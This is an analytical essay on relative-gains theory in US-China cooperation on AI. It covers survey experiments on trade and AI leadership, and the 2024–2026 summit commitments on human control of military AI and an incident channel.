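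Compensation should work better among allies than between rivals. Suppose a ban on servicing machines in China is worth 5 units to the United States. The ban gives the Netherlands 1 unit of security but costs it 2 in lost income, so the Netherlands refuses. If the United States pays it 1.5, the Netherlands gains 0.5 and the United States still gains 3.5. The United States has little reason to fear a richer Netherlands, whereas the same payment to China would strengthen its main rival. Money would not be enough, however, to persuade an ally that mainly feared dependence.

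Allies would also have to take part in any limit on AI that the United States negotiated with China. Otherwise American companies could move their largest training runs to Norway or Japan, and Beijing would have good reason to count allied data centers as American. But a freeze would hold back Mistral and other allied developers while they were behind, leaving their countries dependent on American models for as long as it lasted. Allied governments could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to those models in return. If Washington refused, China could try to divide the allies by offering them chips, models or the sales they had given up.

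## What publics and policy elites think about relative gains

A government's motives for refusing an agreement are rarely clear from its decisions. Experiments can separate possible motives more cleanly, because researchers can describe the same agreement to two groups of people, change only what the other country gets, and compare the answers. Most such experiments ask ordinary Americans about trade. The evidence on AI comes mainly from opinion polls, and there is little systematic evidence about the officials who would negotiate an agreement.

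### Experiments on trade

In an early experiment reported in *Motivations for choice*, Rousseau (2002) asked students at four American universities and a separate sample of Virginians about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to one other country. That country was Russia, China, Japan or Canada, chosen at random for each person. People were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

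Grieco would expect k, the sensitivity to relative gains, to be low toward Canada and high toward China. The answers about Japan and Russia fit less well, because Japan was an ally and Russia was a former enemy with thousands of nuclear weapons. Respondents may have been thinking more about economic competition than about war. Rousseau also found that many people followed other rules. Some preferred equal outcomes, and some compared gains when both countries were winning but looked only at their own result when facing a loss.

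Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a stricter test in December 2013. They described a trade policy to a nationally representative sample of 2,350 Americans and randomly varied who would gain or lose jobs. One group read that both countries would gain jobs, and another read that the United States would gain and its partner would lose. The American gain was the same in both versions, so people who cared about relative gains should have preferred the second. On a four-point scale, support averaged 2.78 in one group and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

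Respondents disagreed more than this average suggests. People who scored above the median on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, liked the policy more when the partner country lost jobs. People below the median preferred both countries to gain. The half of the sample that thought trade helps one country at another's expense also preferred the partner to lose. In Grieco's formula, k was positive for some respondents and negative for others.

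Even the respondents who wanted the partner to lose may not all have been comparing gains. They tended to think the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, although Mutz and Kim had kept the American gain constant.

Favoring one's own country is also different from caring about relative gains. Only 22% of respondents supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad, but a person indifferent to relative gains could also reject it because America would lose a job. *How much is one American worth* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) argues from experiments in the United States and Canada that people favor their compatriots more strongly when they see trade as a competition.

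Yeung and Quek suspected that two motives had canceled out in the 2013 experiment. A policy that puts foreigners out of work improves America's relative position, but it also hurts people, which many respondents dislike. So in August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they tested the two situations separately. They recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results held when they reweighted the sample to match the population.

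Some respondents read that removing import limits would benefit both countries, and half of them also read that the trading partner would benefit significantly more. Others read that imposing limits would help Americans and hurt the partner, and some of them also read that the partner would lose significantly more than Americans gained. The table shows how the extra information changed average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

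| Extra information | Partner is China | Partner is an unnamed country |
|---|---|---|
| both gain, but the partner gains more | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| the partner loses more than the United States gains | −0.57 | −0.80 |

When both countries gained, respondents reacted roughly as realists would expect, though the drop for the unnamed country could be due to chance. The difference between China and the unnamed country is also uncertain. Judging by the published significance levels, a difference that large would appear about 11% of the time even if naming China did not change the effect.

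Under Grieco's formula, a measure is more attractive the more it hurts the partner, but respondents liked a measure less when the partner lost, even during a trade war with China. When they explained their answers about China, the share who expressed concern for others rose by 16 percentage points, while worry about retaliation did not increase. The experiment therefore fits the purely defensive version of the formula, which counts a gap only when the partner is ahead.

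A partner's larger gain can also seem unfair, whether or not it is dangerous. Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun found that Americans' sense of fairness about trade is one-sided, because they object more to an unequal deal when the other country comes out ahead. People with a defensive concern for relative gains would give much the same answers. Asking about a harmless partner such as Canada would help to tell the two motives apart, since people who care about fairness should still object if Canada gains more, while people who fear a rival's strength should not.

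### When a country expects to decline

Grieco also expected k to rise when a state's relative power is falling. In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) tested a version of this idea in online surveys of 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese between November 2020 and February 2021. Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country, and most also saw a forecast of how the two economies would compare by 2030. Respondents then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

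| Forecast | Average support, Americans | Average support, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| own country rises relative to an unnamed partner | no significant change | no significant change |
| own country declines relative to an unnamed partner | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China overtakes the United States | 0.1 | about 0.6 |

Expecting to decline made people in both countries less willing to trade, while expecting to rise made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues describe the fall in support from 0.7 to 0.1 as a drop of 86%, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, support would fall from 3.7 to 3.1, a drop of 16%.

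The Chinese answers make the results harder to explain by power alone. People who read that China would overtake the United States had the least reason to fear trading with it, yet they were the least supportive of the four Chinese groups. Naming the rival apparently mattered more than who was rising. This could also be true of the Americans, because every American who read about an agreement with China also read that China would overtake the United States. The researchers told no one how the gains from the agreement would be divided, so the experiment measures reactions to a rival's rise more directly than reactions to its gains.

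### Polls on leadership in AI

An early survey experiment on AI addressed the relative-gains problem more directly than most later polls. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports how Americans responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened an arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

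On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to one barely predicted their answers to the other (the correlation was −0.05). Many people therefore saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Some respondents had first read a short news article. An article with a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. Articles that called for staying ahead of China or appealed to common humanity had little effect. The question's examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards, which would require much less sacrifice from either country than a limit on training.

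RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost the same, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10. People more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China rather than fears about AI.

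Americans seem less committed. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted in late June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

The two surveys' results could differ because of their response scales, even if opinion did not change. Pew offered respondents a choice of words, while RAND offered numbers and defined 10 as "critical to U.S. national interest." Pew's result could accurately be reported as 43% or 77%, depending on whether "somewhat important" counts, and RAND's could be reported as 37% or 72%.

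Pew Research Center also asked who was ahead in AI. 12% chose the United States, 36% chose China, 18% thought the two were about equal, and a third were not sure. Negotiators, however, would use estimates that put American models some months ahead. Even if Washington expected a freeze to preserve the American lead, many voters could therefore think it would preserve China's.

### Safety or the lead?

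Voters can value leading in AI and still be willing to give up the lead for something else. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the company's poll of 2,299 voters a year earlier, a majority wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development.

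This evidence suggests that many voters would accept a relative loss in return for safety, the opposite of what realists expect from states. The evidence is limited, because the April question presented the loss only as a possibility and did not say how bad a Chinese lead would be. Someone who thinks China is already ahead, as many of Pew's respondents did, also gives up little by choosing safety.

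Swartz does not name a client for these polls. Change Research works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. The sponsor's interest is clearer in the poll described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), which was paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than believed that America must lead China in technology. Musicians and actors have an obvious stake in copyright. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which results to publish. Even an impartial poll that measured the two opinions separately would not show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

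Three versions of a question about restraint show how much the wording can matter:

- Should the United States slow down AI development to make it safer?
- Should it slow down even if China then takes the lead?
- Should it slow down if China does the same and inspectors can check?

The first version leaves out the downside, and the second assumes that China will race. Only the third describes a mutual limit, though it assumes that inspections work. None of the polls described here asked the third version. The Change Research question resembles the second, so the majority for safety might have been larger if the question had said that the rules would also bind China, or smaller if it had mentioned the risk of cheating.

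### Who should oversee advanced AI?

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) come closest to asking about international control. They analyze further answers from the 2,000 people in RAND's survey, so their results are not independent evidence. 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Since 72% gave American leadership a 6 or more, at least half must have rated both that highly.

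The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above." Of those who chose another option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans are broadly open to arrangements that involve more than one country.

That conclusion goes further than the answers support. The options did not mention China. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, and a multinational partnership could consist of the United States and its allies. Running an AI system is also different from enforcing a limit on one. People who chose "none of the above" may have distrusted every institution on the list rather than having no opinion.

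Respondents who were one point more concerned about a Chinese lead had about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. Their concern had no clear link to choosing a multinational partnership. Respondents who rated monitoring one point more important had about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. These are correlations, but they suggest that fear of China attracts people to American control without necessarily turning them against international control.

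### How opinion reaches policy

Public opinion can limit which agreements a government can make. A US treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can always block it, and Republicans alone could supply that many. In the June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making executive agreements, but their successors can usually withdraw from these easily. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, though Nguyen and colleagues point out that the leadership consulted the public on how to respond to the trade war and wants to avoid open discontent.

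Leaders also influence voters, who hear them say that China must not win and may repeat it to pollsters. Events can change opinions too, and all the AI polls described here took place before the first break-ins by AI agents became public in July 2026 and the September calls to slow down.

Realists could keep their theory even if voters were indifferent to relative gains, because Waltz and Powell explain a state's refusal to cooperate mainly by the outside pressures on it. Voters' resentment of China's success does not prove the theory right either, since resentment is not a calculation about survival. Opinion data are better evidence about domestic explanations. For example, if an American government refused a fair and verified limit on AI that most voters wanted, public pressure would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

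### Officials, legislators and experts

The people who would negotiate a limit on AI know more than most voters and have more to lose by being wrong. There is little evidence about how they compare gains, and most of it is indirect. *Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun, 2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on interwar diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany. It starts from the finding that some people care more than others about how their partner fares. If diplomats also differ in this way, the outcome of a negotiation depends partly on who conducts it, and neorealism gives little weight to that factor.

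Archives can contain reasoning that officials did not intend to publish, such as Kissinger's memo about seeking an American edge in missile defense. But historians usually have to wait decades for such documents. Officials in the same government can also disagree, as the Commerce Department and the Pentagon did over the FSX fighter. American diplomats, intelligence officers and trade negotiators could likewise give different answers to a survey about AI.

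Experiments on the public may still be a reasonable guide to what elites think. In a 2022 article, Kertzer pooled 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups differed less than political scientists tend to assume. Those experiments covered many subjects, so the similarity may not hold for a secret negotiation over a technology that could decide the balance of power. Legislators' votes and speeches are easier to study, but they reflect campaigning as well as what legislators believe. Systematic evidence on what military officers think about relative gains in AI is even scarcer.

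The evidence on Chinese elites is mostly anecdotal. It includes Beall's conversations in Beijing, the blog post by Liu at DeepSeek, and comments from experts whom state newspapers chose to quote. These experts may be closer to policymakers than Liu is, but they have little freedom to disagree in public. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues is far more systematic, but it covers ordinary citizens' views on trade.

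A better study would show American and Chinese officials the same three-year limit on AI and randomly vary its terms. Some would read that both countries gain 3, others that their own country gains 3 and the rival 6. The study could also vary how reliable inspections were and how likely a catastrophe would be without the limit. If officials rejected the unequal version even with reliable inspections, fear of cheating could not be the reason. Honest answers would be hard to get, because Chinese officials would have little reason to trust promises of anonymity, and officials in both countries would know that admitting they could accept the smaller gain might weaken their side in a real negotiation.

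## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

Governments publish at least some of what they agree to, though their officials may hide how they compare gains. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Since then, four meetings between their presidents have produced commitments on AI.

### What each view predicts

Realists expect rivals to talk, set up hotlines and give up things neither of them wants, because none of this changes who is stronger. They do not expect either side to limit how capable its AI becomes. Institutionalists expect small agreements to lead to larger ones. Those who think a shared danger can outweigh the rivalry expect real limits once leaders believe in the danger.

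| View | What it expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | talks, hotlines and bans on things neither side wants | a limit on capability, especially one that helped the side that was behind |
| Institutionalist | agreements that go further, or are easier to check, than earlier ones | many years of meetings that only repeat old promises |
| Shared-risk | limits on the most dangerous systems once leaders fear them | leaders who clearly fear the systems but refuse a limit they could verify |

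### Lima, November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and the Chinese account included the same point. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes the statement as brief and non-binding but treats it as something to build on.

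The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons required nothing new of the United States, which had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. There is also little evidence that China wanted to let a machine make those decisions. Neither side can check the other's compliance without seeing inside its nuclear command system, which a nuclear power would be very reluctant to show a rival.

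The promise still allows AI to help detect an attack or plan a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He favors adding more detailed rules and bringing in Russia, Britain and France.

That newsletter credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement, the kind of progress institutionalists expect. But the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for well over a year. They may also have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

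### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent did confirm the talks and counted them among the meeting's three most important achievements.

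Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. As with the NPT, both governments would gain relative to outsiders. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) explains that the subject had become urgent because American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

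Bessent also told CNBC that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead," and that he doubted they would be happening if China were that far ahead. He was speaking to an American audience that might have disliked the talks, so the remark may have been partly reassurance. If he meant it, he cared about relative position even when discussing a danger to both countries. A lead that makes Washington willing to talk could also make Beijing unwilling to accept a limit, just as the American lead made Moscow unwilling before the Soviet Union reached parity.

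Even shared safety rules can favor one side. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent wanted to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world." Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

### Washington, September 2026

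Bessent had expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The two teams met the weekend before Xi's September 23–25 state visit to Washington.

By then the first break-ins by AI agents had become public and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

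The two governments published nearly identical commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." SI stands for "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has the same wording with "AI" in place of "SI."

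The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese text does not use the term. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Both texts use the word "next," so both governments apparently counted the September meeting as the first.

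Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

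Concern for relative gains is a small obstacle to setting up such a channel but could be a larger obstacle to using it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel limited to communication, so that it gives neither side an advantage. Suppose a warning would spare each country a loss of 2 units. Under Grieco's formula, the warning is worth 2 to the sender at any k. But if it also reveals something about the sender's models that is worth 1 unit to the rival, the rival gains 3 and the warning is worth 2 − k to the sender. A government with k above 2 would then not report the incident, and the other side might never learn of it.

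Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A realist would have predicted a very similar reason.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, Bessent said in a speech that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not announce any commitment to slow down. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, shortly after the United States tightened its restrictions on chips.

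The main result on AI comes from Bessent's account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese accounts do not clearly confirm this. Xinhua's Russian-language report presents the call for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control as Xi's own appeal. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on superintelligence, but did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's version, so Beijing may accept it.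 But without a common text, the two governments could later disagree about what they promised.

Bessent's wording goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. If an officer launched a thousand drones that then chose their own targets, a human would still have been "involved." Bessent also did not say which operations count as major. An outside observer would struggle to tell whether a person had made a decision or had only approved what a machine recommended.

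In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that goal and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition." The two countries may have been able to reach the understanding because it was separate from their competition.

| Meeting | Commitment | Did both sides announce it? | Can the other side check it? |
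|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | yes | no |
| Beijing, May 2026 | start an official dialogue on AI | China did formally, and Bessent confirmed it | yes, by attending |
| Washington, September 2026 | continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | yes, in nearly the same words | it can test the channel, but cannot know what the other leaves out |
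| Shenzhen, November 2026 | humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent did, but Chinese accounts mention only Xi's appeal | no |

### From Shenzhen to Miami

The dialogue has held at least one session, in September. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that the next session was still due that month. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a separate November session by December 5. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may regard the Shenzhen talks as the promised exchange.

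Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting this year. The known unfinished business is mostly about trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of a tariff truce. The two governments also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could include AI, but no limit on AI development appears to be on the agenda for Miami.

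### How well the predictions fit

The realist prediction fits the record best so far. The two governments have agreed to talk, set up a channel and renounced something that neither seems to have wanted. Werbach (2025) predicted in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither country would give up using AI for cyberattacks, recruiting spies or disrupting enemy systems, and neither has promised to.

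Realists could be right about this outcome even if concern about relative gains did not cause it. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI. Milner's objection to Grieco applies here too, because a president who dislikes such rules in general might refuse a limit even if China were no threat, and the result would look the same.

Institutionalists can point to some growth in cooperation. A 2024 statement about nuclear weapons became a broader one about military decisions in 2026, and a single round of talks in Geneva became a regular dialogue with an emergency channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Unofficial contacts also continued even when relations were at their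 worst. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says mutual interest rather than trust has sustained its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University.

The case that cooperation has progressed steadily is still weak. The first official dialogue lapsed after one round, and the second began under a different American president for partly different reasons. The promises have become broader but no easier to verify. Institutionalists would need to show that the Lima statement made the later agreements easier to reach, and the public record does not establish this.

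The shared-risk view is the hardest to judge, because its prediction applies only once leaders believe in the danger. Fear did affect the agenda, since worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks preceded the May agreement, and an incident channel is a sensible response to the break-ins that followed. But Trump was dismissing talk of catastrophe less than two weeks before he agreed to the channel. If he did not believe in the danger, the absence of a limit does not refute the prediction. However, inferring his disbelief from his refusal of a limit would be like choosing k after the fact.

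### Why two years settle little

All three views allow for small early steps, so they differ mainly on what happens later. Suppose someone starts out thinking the views are equally likely to be right. Suppose also that the chance of two years passing without a limit on capability is 95% under the realist view, 85% under the institutionalist view and 75% under the shared-risk view. After two years without a limit, the probability of the realist view should rise only from 33% to 37% (0.95/2.55).

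A decade without a limit would be stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 90% under the realist view and 40% and 30% under the other two, the probability of the realist view would rise to 56%. These figures are invented and the views are not strictly exclusive, but a delay of about that length has a Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first limits on missiles.

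There may not be that much time with AI, and a few events could be more informative than years of summits. If a Chinese or American company lost control of a system and its government promptly warned the other, even though the warning revealed something useful about the company's models, realists would find that hard to explain. If the other government learned of the accident from the news, the channel would look more like the gesture realists expect. An offer of a verified limit would be an even better test, because the other side would have to accept it, propose different terms or refuse.
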